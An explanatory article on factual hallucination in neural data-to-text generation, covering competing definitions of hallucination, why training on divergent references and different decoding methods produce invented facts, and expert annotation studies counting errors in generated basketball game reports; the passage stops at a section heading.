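# Factual hallucination in neural data-to-text generation, and its cost for automatically written news

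## Turning records into text, and what counts as a hallucination

Data-to-text generation systems automatically turn structured input, such as a table, a set of database records or a list of facts, into prose. A weather service can use one to turn temperatures and wind speeds into a written forecast. A sports site can use one to turn a box score, the table of statistics for one game, into a game report. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) lists financial reports and health care among the other uses ("NLG" is natural language generation, the wider field of programs that write). The newer systems write fluently but are sometimes wrong. For example, a game report may credit a player with points he or she never scored. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. They disagree about what else the word covers, and the definition they choose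 changes how many errors they count in the same text.

The input to a data-to-text system is a set of records. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) describes a basketball record as an entity, a type, a value and a flag for the home or away team. For example, "Dwight Howard, points, 26, home" means that Howard scored 26 points for the home team. One real game yields hundreds of records.

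| | Northport Herons | Eastvale Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Home or away | home | away |
| Wins and losses after the game | 8–3 | 5–6 |
| Points at half-time | 48 | 55 |
| Final points | 104 | 97 |
| Leading scorers | Ruiz 31, Marsh 12 | Abbot 22 |

A program that reports on this game has to choose what to say and how to say it. The traditional design, which Osuji and colleagues trace to Reiter and Dale, does this in stages. The program selects content (for example, the result and Ruiz's 31 points, but not Marsh's 12), orders it, groups it into sentences, chooses the words, decides where to replace names with pronouns, and assembles the finished text.

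### Templates and neural generators

In a template system, people write the sentences and rules in advance and leave slots for the data. One template might be "The [home team] beat the [away team] [home points]–[away points]", with a rule that it applies only if the home team scored more. The program copies values from the table into the slots, so it can report 25 points for Ruiz only if that is the figure in the table or someone linked the slot to the wrong column. This is why Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, describe factual errors in rule-based systems as simply bugs in the code or mistakes in the source data. However, templates take a lot of work to write and produce stiff text. Each new kind of sentence needs a new template, and templates for basketball are of little help with company results.

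Whether a rule-based system avoids hallucination depends on who writes its rules. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) describes a generator whose rules were written by a large language model. Human annotators still found facts in its output that the data did not support. It produced fewer of these errors than BART, an older neural model trained for the task, but more than a large language model prompted to write the text directly. The paper suggests that errors accumulated because some of the example texts behind the rules came from a language model and may have contained hallucinations, and because some of the rules were faulty, though a person can find and correct faulty rules.

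A neural generator has no slots. It is a trained network that writes one word at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next word from the input and the words so far. If $x$ is the record and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the words of the text, the probability of the whole text is

$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$

Suppose the text so far is "Ruiz led the Herons with". A good model puts most of the probability on "31", but it also gives some to 22, because it is in the same table, and to 25, because it is a common total for leading scorers in basketball writing. The program picks a number, appends it and moves on to the next word. The formula doesn't require the number to come from the right cell, or even from the table. Training on texts that include information missing from their records makes such errors more likely.

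Today's large language models also write from learned probabilities, and scale alone has not eliminated factual errors. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter had two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, summarise professional basketball games from play-by-play data. The researchers marked 3,312 factual errors by hand in 180 summaries, about 18 per summary.

A neural generator usually learns the task from pairs, each consisting of a record and a reference text, which is a human-written text about the same data. Osuji and colleagues counted 63 datasets in 90 studies from 2017 to 2022, but a handful carry much of the research. Four of those, and one newer collection, matter most for the evidence on hallucination:

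- RotoWire pairs box scores from the NBA, the North American professional basketball league, with game reports of about 300 words.
- E2E pairs up to eight attributes of a single restaurant with a short description, 13 words on average.
- WebNLG pairs small sets of fact triples (subject, relation, object, as in "Dublin, capital of, Ireland") with text that expresses them.
- ToTTo pairs a Wikipedia table, with a few cells highlighted, with one sentence, from which annotators cut whatever the table did not support.
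- QUINTD-1 collects fresh records from five live data sources, weather, sport and product specifications among them, and has no reference texts.

### Kinds of error

To sort the errors, we need two facts about this invented example that are not in the table. Suppose that the Herons had also won their previous two games and play their next game at home.

| Sentence | Compared with the record | Compared with the world |
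|---|---|---|
| "Ruiz led the Herons with 22 points." | contradicts it | false |
| "It was the Herons' third win in a row." | no entry | true |
| "The Herons visit Ridgeway on Friday." | no entry | false |
| "Ruiz scored 31 points and Marsh 12." (the entire report) | agrees | true, but leaves out who won |
| "Ruiz scored 31 for the Herons and Abbot added 22." | agrees, word for word | true, but misleading |

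The usual vocabulary for the top three rows comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. An intrinsic hallucination is a statement that the input contradicts. Their example for data-to-text is a report that gives the Houston Rockets' record as 18–4 when the table lists 18 wins and 5 losses, and the 22 points for Ruiz are an error of the same sort. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the input neither supports nor contradicts. In their example the same report adds that Houston "has won two straight games and six of their last seven", and the table holds nothing about earlier games. (For data-to-text the survey also describes extrinsic content as "irrelevant to the input", which is a worse fit. A winning streak is perfectly relevant to a game report. It just isn't in the table.)

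By this definition, both the winning streak and the trip to Ridgeway are extrinsic hallucinations, although one is true. Ji and colleagues note that extrinsic content can be correct and even helpful, but that most researchers still treat it with caution because nobody can verify it from the source.

The fourth row is an omission, where the text leaves out a fact that it should have stated. A restaurant description in E2E can reasonably mention all eight attributes, so a missing one counts against the system. But no 300-word text can convey a thousand data points, so Thomson and colleagues consider it inevitable that long reports leave out some data. They treat the choice of facts as a matter of content selection rather than accuracy. A report can leave out Marsh's 12 points, but by any newspaper's standard it must include the result of the game. Telling acceptable omissions from failures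 requires some idea of what readers want.

Every number in the last row is right, so a check that compares values one by one will pass it, but the word "added" wrongly implies that Abbot plays for the Herons. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, give a nearly identical case, in which a report on a Memphis win says that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the losing team. They classify this as a "context error", one of six categories that their annotators use. In a blog post that year, Reiter argued that such misleading wording is as unacceptable as a wrong fact in most uses of data-to-text.

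### Checking against the data or against the world

That table uses two standards. Faithfulness is agreement between the text and the input data, while factual accuracy is agreement between the text and the world, whatever the input contains. A text can meet either standard without meeting the other. The winning streak is accurate but unfaithful. If the official scorer typed 31 when Ruiz scored 30, "Ruiz scored 31" is faithful but false.

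The standard test case is the venue. The record marks the Herons as the home team but has no entry for where they played, and a generator writes that the game took place in Northport. Whether this is a hallucination depends on whether the text is checked against the data or against the world. Thomson and Reiter discuss the same inference for the Memphis Grizzlies, whose home games are nearly always in Memphis, though the league occasionally stages games abroad. Writing "in Memphis" is always an error when checked against the data, but when checked against the world it is an error only for the rare games played elsewhere.

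Thomson and Reiter judge a text against the real world rather than the system's input, mainly because they think readers want that. It is also practical, since an annotator who knows basketball can look up what happened on any website without working out whether each fact was in the input, and the systems being compared may have had different inputs. Thomson and colleagues later added a stronger argument. Likely but uncertain inferences are much of what makes a written summary worth having alongside a table, and a standard that forbids them would discourage systems from making them. They also point out that a system may draw on other databases or the whole internet, which makes its "input" almost impossible to specify.

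One reason to judge text against the data rather than the world is the purpose of the task. *Revisiting Challenges* argues that content without grounding in the records would "defeat the purpose" of building and testing generators that are meant to be grounded in facts. Another reason is that judging against the world can reward lucky guesses. Thomson and Reiter consider a system that names the Phoenix Suns' next opponent with no information about the schedule. They call the sentence "pure hallucination", but under their rule it is not an error if it happens to be true. A blind guess at the next opponent in a league of thirty teams is right about once in 29 tries, while a guess that a home game was in the home city is almost always right. When both guesses are right, the world standard gives them the same mark. Even a good guess about venue can get the details wrong. An example text that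 Thomson and Reiter assembled from the output of several systems places a Phoenix home game in the Talking Stick Resort Arena, which was then called the US Airways Center.

Most researchers identify hallucinations by comparing the text with its source data. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found that this was by far the most common method. Only seven papers checked against outside knowledge, and for 11 it was unclear what the annotators had checked against. Researchers in neighbouring fields also compare the text with its source. For image descriptions, *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) counts as a hallucination any factual claim that cannot be verified from the image, but not hedged wording such as "it looks like". *ToolHACE* (2026), which covers language-model replies based on the output of software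 tools, counts any factual content that the tool output does not support, and has separate labels for altered values, additions and omissions.

The data standard identifies sentences that the generator had no basis for, which is what a developer needs to know, while the world standard identifies sentences that would misinform a reader. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues, roughly, that anyone who calls something a hallucination should first specify the reference world, the inputs available to the system, and the policy for conflicts between sources. An error rate without those details is hard to interpret, and rates based on different standards are not comparable.

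But the data standard has a problem too, because what "follows from the data" depends on what else one assumes. If we assume that home teams play in their home city, "in Northport" does follow from the record. Onderková and Dušek, in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, looked for such assumptions in LogicNLG, a set of tables with human-written claims. They translated the tables and claims into a logic programming language and found that about 80% of the claims could be derived. They then checked 20 of the claims that seemed to lack a premise. In ten cases the translation was at fault, in six the claim contained a wrong entity, and in four there was an unstated assumption, such as that years BCE count backwards or that the last row of a table is a total. This is work in progress on a tiny sample, so the proportions mean little, but it shows that human writers rely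 on premises that are not in the table.

### Van Deemter's critique

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, argues that the existing definitions do not even agree on simple cases. The argument compares three of them. The intrinsic/extrinsic distinction and the annotators' six categories are two. The third is a two-way test of logical consequence: a text hallucinates if it does not follow from the input, and omits something if the input does not follow from it. Take an input with three facts about a place called x: it is a restaurant, the food is Italian and the price is low. Four possible outputs get these labels:

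| Output | Two-way test | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Six categories | Logic-based class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | omission | no label | no label | 1, too weak |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic | word error | 2, too strong |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | both | extrinsic | word error | 3a, independent |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | both | intrinsic | no label | 3b, contradictory |

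The two-way test does not distinguish the bottom two rows, although one output contradicts the input and the other does not. The intrinsic/extrinsic scheme puts the middle two rows in the same category, although one output keeps all the facts in the input and the other omits two. Van Deemter objects that these mergers group together kinds of misinformation that carry different risks. The comparison is slightly unfair to the six categories, which Thomson and Reiter designed for checking text against the world. According to a footnote, "Norwegian" could also count as a wrong name.

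The last column is the proposed replacement. It classifies outputs by whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. If both hold, the two match (class 0). If only the output follows, the output is too weak, and if only the input follows, it is too strong. If neither follows, the two either contradict each other (3b) or are independent (3a). Two further subclasses cover empty outputs ("x is Italian or not") and self-contradictory ones ("x is a veggie steak restaurant"). The scheme also works for numbers. If the input puts the temperature between 20 and 30 degrees, an output of "between 25 and 35" is independent of it.

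This classification is tidier than what came before, but it applies in full only to systems that are supposed to express everything in their input. Under it, "The Herons beat the Foxes 104–97" is too weak, as is any selective report, so class 1 cannot by itself count as a fault in journalism. The winning streak and the trip to Ridgeway both fall into class 3a, although one is true and the other false, because the classification does not depend on truth in the world. The venue is as hard to classify as before. Van Deemter met the same problem in a pilot study of commercial advertisements. The texts added information that was absent from the input but very probably right, and Van Deemter left open whether those additions were hallucinations.

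The scheme has other gaps because it uses classical logic. It does not measure how much a text adds or leaves out, and it ignores topic, so "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same class as "x is a veggie restaurant". Anyone applying it must also decide how to treat vague words, such as whether a temperature above 22 degrees implies that the day is warm, and must read each sentence in context. A strictly literal reading would mark "wall-to-wall sunshine" as a hallucination about walls and would not flag "Abbot added 22". Van Deemter suggests that a logic of beliefs and intentions might eventually cover texts that mislead by omission, such as a forecast that does not mention a hurricane, but does not claim that any existing system could apply it.

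Calò (2026) made the first attempt to apply the classification to real data-to-text output, in *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, a doctoral thesis that van Deemter co-supervised. Applying it proved feasible but not straightforward. Human annotators reached low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain, while language models showed some promise at the same task.

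## Why generators trained on records and texts invent facts

The usual method of training a generator teaches it to write sentences that the input record does not support, such as "The Herons visit Ridgeway on Friday" in a report on the Herons' game. A short derivation from the training objective shows why. The derivation does not cover errors such as giving Ruiz 22 points when the correct figure is in the table. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for those errors, but most are still conjectures.

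### What the training loss rewards

In training, the network receives a record $x$ and a reference text $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the reference more probable. The quantity it minimises is the loss, the negative log-probability of each reference word given the data and the earlier reference words:

$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$

A word adds nothing to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The formula doesn't compare the word with the record, so if the reporter wrote "Ridgeway", it counts as the right answer even if the reporter got it from somewhere else.

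Averaging the loss over all records and references shows what kind of generator minimises it. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the distribution of texts that human writers produce for a given record. As Kang and Hashimoto (2020) explain in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, the average loss differs only by a constant from a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

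$E[L] = H(p_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p)$

The first term, the entropy, measures how much the human texts vary, and training does not change it. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the generator's distribution equals the writers'. So the loss is lowest when the generator produces every kind of text exactly as often as the writers do, including texts with facts from outside the record.

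Suppose that 40% of the reference reports name the home team's next opponent, and that the input contains neither the schedule nor any clue to which writers will mention it. Let $q$ be the probability that the generator names an opponent. That choice contributes on average

$-0.4 \log q - 0.6 \log(1-q)$

to the loss. The derivative is zero at $q = 0.4$, where the contribution is 0.67. A more cautious generator with $q = 0.05$ would incur 1.23, and one that never named an opponent would incur an infinite loss as soon as a single reference did. A perfectly trained generator therefore names an opponent in 40% of the texts we sample from it.

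The generator then has to guess which team to name, and in a league of thirty teams, a blind guess among the 29 others is right about once in 29 tries. So about 1.4% of its reports will name the right team and 38.6% will name a wrong one. Neither more training pairs of the same kind nor a larger network will help, because the input lacks the necessary information. Thomson, Zhao and Sripada found in *Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality* that adding this information to the input does help, at least by automatic measures.

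Published examples of basketball text look much like these guesses. *Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling* (2019) includes a sentence in which the Denver Nuggets go to Boston on Friday and again on Wednesday.

### References that contain more than the records

When a reference text contains facts that its record lacks, researchers call this mismatch source-reference divergence. It is common. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* found no matching box-score entry for about 40% of the content of RotoWire's game reports. In a sample of 30 reports, 44% of the unsupported content concerned history, such as recent form or career highs, and 21% concerned the schedule. The rest covered moments within the game, combined statistics for several players, and conclusions such as that one player had carried the team.

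The journalists who wrote those reports had watched the season and had other sources, so their additions were mostly good journalism. In other datasets, the mismatch comes from how researchers paired records with texts. WikiBio, for example, matches the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the first sentence of the article, although nobody wrote the sentence from the box. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) adds that tables tend to be compact and specific while the texts are more general, which makes some divergence hard to avoid.

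*Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) discusses a WikiBio entry for the cyclist Kian Emadi. The infobox lists his discipline, his teams and the year he turned professional. The reference sentence adds that he is British and was born on 29 July 1992, neither of which is in the infobox. From thousands of sentences like this one, a network can learn to open a biography with a date of birth in brackets, so it may supply a date even when the infobox has none.

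Unsupported references also account for a large part of the loss. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection that pairs news text with headlines, and found that 35% contained facts absent from the text. One headline added the word "Thursday" to a story that mentioned no day. The average loss was 34.3 on the unsupported headlines and 20.5 on the supported ones. Training a network to minimise the total loss therefore strongly encourages it to add plausible details, such as a day of the week, that the text does not contain.

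Divergence seems to explain only some hallucinations. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) studied E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions that people wrote from the records. It found that omissions were more common than hallucinations and that cleaning the data reduced errors. But Ji and colleagues point to hallucinations in models trained on ToTTo, even though its annotators had cut the unsupported material. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) attributes extrinsic errors mainly to divergence and intrinsic ones to a poor internal representation of the input.

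### Why picking the likeliest word changes the rate

The 40% figure applies if the program samples, choosing each word at random according to its probability. Many systems instead take the most likely word at each step, a method called greedy decoding. The rate of invented opponents can then fall to zero or rise to 100%, depending on how the other reports are worded.

If the 60% of reports without a next opponent stop after describing the game, stopping is the likeliest continuation at that point, and a greedy generator never names an opponent. Those 60% might instead go on to ten different closing remarks, each starting with a different word and each with a probability of 6%, while the other 40% all continue with "Next". "Next" is then the likeliest word, so the generator names an opponent in every report. It also tends to name the same opponent each time, whichever team was slightly more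 frequent in training.

Searching for the most likely whole text can have the same effect. Beam search approximates this search by keeping several partial texts at once and returning the one with the highest total probability. Suppose that 60% of human reports name no opponent and end in one of a hundred equally common wordings, so each wording has a probability of 0.6%. The other 40% use one stock sentence to name one of 29 equally common teams, so each version of that sentence has a probability of about 1.4%. The most likely ending then names an opponent, although most human reports do not.

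Machine translation provides experimental evidence. Its training data sometimes contain "copy noise", where the translation is just the original sentence repeated. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that if 1% of the training pairs are copies and a sentence has more than 100 equally good translations, the most likely output is the copy, even for a model that fits the data perfectly. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), about 50% of beam search outputs were copies when about 10% of the training examples were copies. Greedy decoding was affected much less in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), because the first word of a copy is improbable and only a wide beam keeps the copy as a candidate long enough for it to score highest.

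For a fact in the record, choosing the most likely word, known as greedy decoding, usually helps. If the generator gives "31" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest over wrong totals, sampling gets Ruiz's points wrong in one report in ten, while greedy decoding always gets them right. This may be one reason why decoding methods that add variety correlate with more hallucination in dialogue systems, as Ji and colleagues mention.

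### Errors about facts that are in the record

A generator can also be wrong when the answer is in front of it. One proposed reason is that a fluent continuation outweighs the input. Tian, Narayan and colleagues, in *Sticking to the Facts*, give the example of Frank Lino, a member of a New York crime family. His fact box contained his birth details and a photo caption, "FBI surveillance photo". A neural generator called him "an American criminal defense attorney". In the type of network they studied, the score for each candidate word $w$ depends on a sum of two vectors. One, $a$, summarises the parts of the record to which the network gives weight, and the other, $h$, mainly summarises the text so far. If $e_w$ is the vector that represents the word, then

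$p(w) \propto \exp\big((a+h)\cdot e_w\big) = \exp(a \cdot e_w)\,\exp(h \cdot e_w)$

so influence from the record and influence from the preceding words multiply. If the record favours "31" over "25" by a factor of five and the wording favours "25" by a factor of ten, "25" comes out twice as likely. The arithmetic shows that this can happen. That it is a major cause of hallucination is, in the words of Tian and colleagues, a conjecture. They did observe low weight on the record for hallucinated words, but also for harmless stock words such as "born".

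Copying a value from the wrong row is a different failure. Box scores make this error easy, since every player has the same columns and many have similar numbers. Ji and colleagues attribute such mix-ups to decoders that attend to the wrong part of the input. An example text in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) has the Nuggets outscoring the Nuggets 28–12 in the third quarter. Divergence may make such errors more common. When *Revisiting Challenges* removed unsupported content from the training texts, models also became more accurate about numbers that were in the table. The paper's explanation is that unsupported sentences make it harder for a model to learn when and where to copy.

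Some facts follow from the record but do not appear in it. A RotoWire record reproduced in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) gives Orlando 18 and 28 points in the first two quarters and Miami 22 and 27. A generator has to add each team's scores to write that Miami led 49–46 at half-time. It also has to check whether a player reached ten in two categories, such as points and rebounds, before calling a performance a "double-double". A text in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* credits John Wall with a double-double for 15 points, seven rebounds and five assists.

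The training data for a generator trained only on finished reports contains the results of such calculations but not the steps. The generator can learn that reports mention half-time leads of a certain size without learning to add. *Revisiting Challenges* prints an output in which the Rockets trail by eight at half-time and then outscore the Nuggets 59–42 "in the third quarter", in a game that ended 108–96. Even if 59–42 was the score for the whole second half, the Rockets would have trailed by five at half-time, not eight. *Operations Guided Neural Networks* calls such inconsistency critical in domains that require calculation, and reports fewer errors when a program does the calculations first.

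Long inputs plausibly make all of this harder. *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) reports an average of 644 records per game. Attention, the mechanism that weighs the parts of the input, divides a total weight of one among them. If the right record gets 100 times the weight of each other record, it receives 84% of the total among 20 records but only 13% among 644. This example illustrates the difficulty but does not predict an error rate, because a network can learn to concentrate the weight more strongly, and modern networks compute many sets of weights at once.

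Longer reports are more likely to contain errors. Even if a generator gets each fact right 98% of the time, only about 55% of reports with 30 independent facts will be free of errors. One error may also lead to others. In training, the network always continues human-written text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Ji and colleagues describe this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as a likely source of errors that grow with the length of the text.

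Finally, large language models retain facts from pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn from a large body of general text. A model may have learned that a famous player averages 30 points, which conflicts with a box score that gives him 12. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a condition under which the model follows the more frequent association. But their theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. For data-to-text generation, that amounts to assuming that the model ignores the table, so the theorem cannot establish whether it does.

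Their experiments are better evidence. They wrote 2,925 questions, each pairing a paragraph that fits two similar scientists with a fact that rules one of them out. Eight configurations of recent models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The questions force a choice and are designed to mislead, so the percentages do not transfer to game reports. Experiments with altered tables test the same idea more directly.

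### Does the "guessing" argument apply when the facts are in the prompt?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more general explanation: training and scoring both reward guessing. The part about training compares generating a response with the simpler task of labelling a given response as valid or erroneous. Any language model can do the labelling if we count a response as valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. They prove that

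$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \dfrac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$

$\text{err}$ is the model's rate of erroneous responses, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate when labelling responses as valid or erroneous ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). A prompt $c$ has $|V_c|$ valid responses and $|E_c|$ erroneous ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which standard pretraining tends to keep small. Roughly, a model that cannot distinguish valid responses from errors will produce errors.

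The theorem allows for prompts, so it applies to a prompt that contains a box score. Its implications depend on whether the prompt contains enough information to determine the answer. The next opponent, like the stranger's birthday in their main example, can't be inferred from a pattern. The worked example above is a case of their "arbitrary facts" model, with silence in place of "I don't know". They show that, with a large training set, a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about $0.4 - 0.4/29$, the same 38.6%.

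Their guaranteed minimum error rate is much weaker for small datasets, because it subtracts a term of $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With RotoWire's roughly 4,900 reports, that term is larger than 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any errors. With a million reports, it would guarantee an error rate of at least about 21% for a calibrated model.

The argument is much weaker for Ruiz's points. The rule "copy the number in Ruiz's row" separates right from wrong answers even for games that the network has never seen. A good enough model could therefore label every candidate correctly, in which case the lower bound falls below zero and no longer implies any errors. Errors can still come from what Kalai and colleagues call "poor models", where the network cannot represent the rule or has not learned it. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK",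 and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt. A related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly. Half-time scores may well be similar, but the theorem does not predict how often a given model will get them wrong.

An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, fits data-to-text generation even less well, because it has no prompts and assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. A box score makes some of them more likely than others, since it supports "Ruiz scored 31" and contradicts "Ruiz scored 22". Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, within this framework, a model that produces statements absent from its training data will hallucinate with high probability. Every report on a new game contains such statements, but the result does not account for the box score the model is given.

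The theorem from Kalai and colleagues assumes that every training response is valid, so whether it applies also depends on the standard of correctness. A journalist's sentence about the next opponent is usually true, so the assumption roughly holds if sentences only have to be true. But if the input data must also support them, the same sentence is an error in the reference, and the theorem no longer applies as stated. The simpler derivation from the training loss still applies, and it predicts that the generator will reproduce the error.

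The other half of their argument concerns scoring. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as either right or wrong. If each wrong answer lost more than 1/28 of a point, a model would score better on average by not answering than by blindly guessing the next opponent.

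Data-to-text research has had a similar incentive. BLEU, a long-standing score, measures how many word sequences a text shares with the reference. *Revisiting Challenges* notes that hallucinated facts can raise this score, while the usual automatic fact checks ignore them because they match no record. A sentence containing "their next game will be at home against" earns credit when the reference has the same words, even if it then names the wrong team. Such a sentence can also lower the score when the reference has no equivalent, so the net effect depends on the dataset. The theory does not show whether a large language model that has learned to guess on exam questions also guesses more when it writes a report from a table.

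### Where the mathematics stops

The loss derivation describes a generator that fits its references perfectly. Real ones do not, and they can hallucinate more or less often than their references. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, measured both rates for dialogue systems whose replies should draw on a supplied text. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one of their three datasets, 62.0% of a sample of human replies contained something that the text did not support. (They counted personal opinions, so the figure would be lower under a definition limited to facts.) After training on that dataset, three models had these rates:

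| Source of the replies | Replies with unsupported content |
|---|---|
| Human references | 62.0% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% |
| DoHA | 68.5% |
| CTRL | 36.0% |

CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with extra input codes that steer it towards statements supported by the supplied text. It often produced such statements by copying that text, and 42% of its replies were supported but did not fit the conversation.

A model that fit its training data perfectly and used plain sampling would have given 62%. Dziri and colleagues suggest four reasons for the extra 19 points in GPT-2: exposure bias, the sensitivity of the loss to noisy references, the decoding method, and patterns learned in pretraining. They did not test these separately. Their decoding method discards the less probable words at each step, which could by itself raise the rate, just as greedy decoding raises the number of invented opponents. The excess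 therefore shows that something besides the references contributes, but we cannot assign it to any one of the four causes.

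## What expert readers find when they count errors in game reports

The theory of why generators invent facts doesn't predict how many errors a finished report will contain. To count them, someone who knows the sport has to check the report line by line. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen have done this for basketball stories written by neural generators published between 2017 and 2020, by human sportswriters, and by two large language models from 2024. The earlier generators made about 7 errors per 100 words, the sportswriters about 0.5, and the language models between 2 and 7, depending on the format of their input data.

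### The protocol

Most earlier evaluations asked people to rate a text's overall accuracy, which says little about a long text with many different errors. Thomson and Reiter had readers mark each wrong statement instead. The procedure has five steps:

1. Candidates on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, mark a story whose errors the researchers already know. Anyone who finds at least 70% of them qualifies. Eighteen people tried. Ten made no real effort, four fell short, and three of the four who qualified took the job. All three were men who regularly played or watched basketball.
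2. All three annotators read every story and look up what really happened in the game.
3. They mark the exact words that are wrong, put each error into one of six categories and supply a correction.
4. If a sentence has several possible corrections, they choose the one with the fewest errors. Suppose a story gives Lou Williams 30 points and 6 rebounds, and those are Solomon Hill's figures. The annotators mark one wrong name, not two wrong numbers.
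5. A researcher merges the three sets of marks and keeps every error that at least two annotators found.

The examples below come from Thomson and Reiter's composite story about a game that Memphis won in Phoenix.

| Category | What the story claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Memphis led 59–42 at half-time | Phoenix led 52–46 |
| Name (including weekdays) | the game was on Monday | it was on Wednesday |
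| Word | Marc Gasol was "leading" Memphis with 18 points | Mike Conley led with 24 |
| Context | Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, as if for Memphis | Thomas played for Phoenix |
| Not checkable | Thomas is averaging 19 points so far this season | the sources give no averages up to a particular date |

(The half-time claim also contains a word error, because the story has Memphis outscoring Phoenix.) The sixth category, "other", is for mistakes that fit nowhere else.

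Annotators spent about 25 minutes on each story and earned $8 for it. With Amazon's 20% fee, three annotators cost about $29 per story, and a researcher needed another half hour to merge their marks. Thomson and Reiter also tried five annotators per story, which cost much more and barely changed the results.

### Twenty errors in 289 words

Thomson and Reiter applied the protocol to 21 stories, seven from each of three neural generators. The stories averaged 289 words. The annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per story, or one for every 14 or 15 words. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words and 19 context errors. Six more were statements classed as "not checkable", three were classed as "other", and for the remaining 21 no two annotators chose the same category.

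Agreement on the categories was 0.79 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa:

$\kappa = \dfrac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce, so a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators agreed much more often about numbers than about words. All three gave the same verdict on 124 of the 184 number errors but on only 29 of the 80 word errors. In 117 of the 418 cases, one annotator marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter looked at these cases and concluded that the annotator had usually missed a real error.

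Some disagreements between annotators had no right answer. For example, they disagreed about whether a frontcourt has two players or three when checking the claim that "the Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage". Other disagreements came from text too garbled to correct. In one sentence from the pilot tests, Phoenix had "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a 118–0 record in a play-off series, although the game was not a play-off.

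*The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* (Thomson and Reiter, 2022) compared three rounds of marking, in which the same annotators read 90 stories from the same three generators. The averages were similar, at 19.6, 20.6 and 20.7 errors per story. Every story had errors, few had fewer than ten, and a handful had 50 or more. The researchers had left out any game that also appeared in the training data, because a generator can memorise the human-written story about such a game and appear as accurate as a person.

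The averages for individual generators were much less stable. The 2019 generator made the most errors of the three in the first round (21.9 per story), the fewest in the second (17.8) and the second most in the third (18.9). The generators wrote about different games, and each round included only 7 to 13 stories from each. The protocol therefore gives a dependable total for this group of generators, but the samples are too small to rank them.

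Thomson and colleagues checked whether the marked errors were real. The three rounds produced a list of 1,836 errors, and four people re-examined the 796 on which the annotators had not agreed exactly. For 95% of those, at least three of the four confirmed the error. Assuming the other 1,040 were right, about 98% of the list is valid. Three of the four checkers were the original annotators, and although they did not see which errors they had marked before, a new panel would have been a stronger test.

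In the same data, each annotator working alone found between 82% and 87% of the errors on the final list, and between 2% and 8% of their marks were wrong. Any two annotators together found at least 95% of the errors. These figures probably overstate the annotators' accuracy a little, because the list consists of errors that they found themselves.

### How many errors sportswriters make

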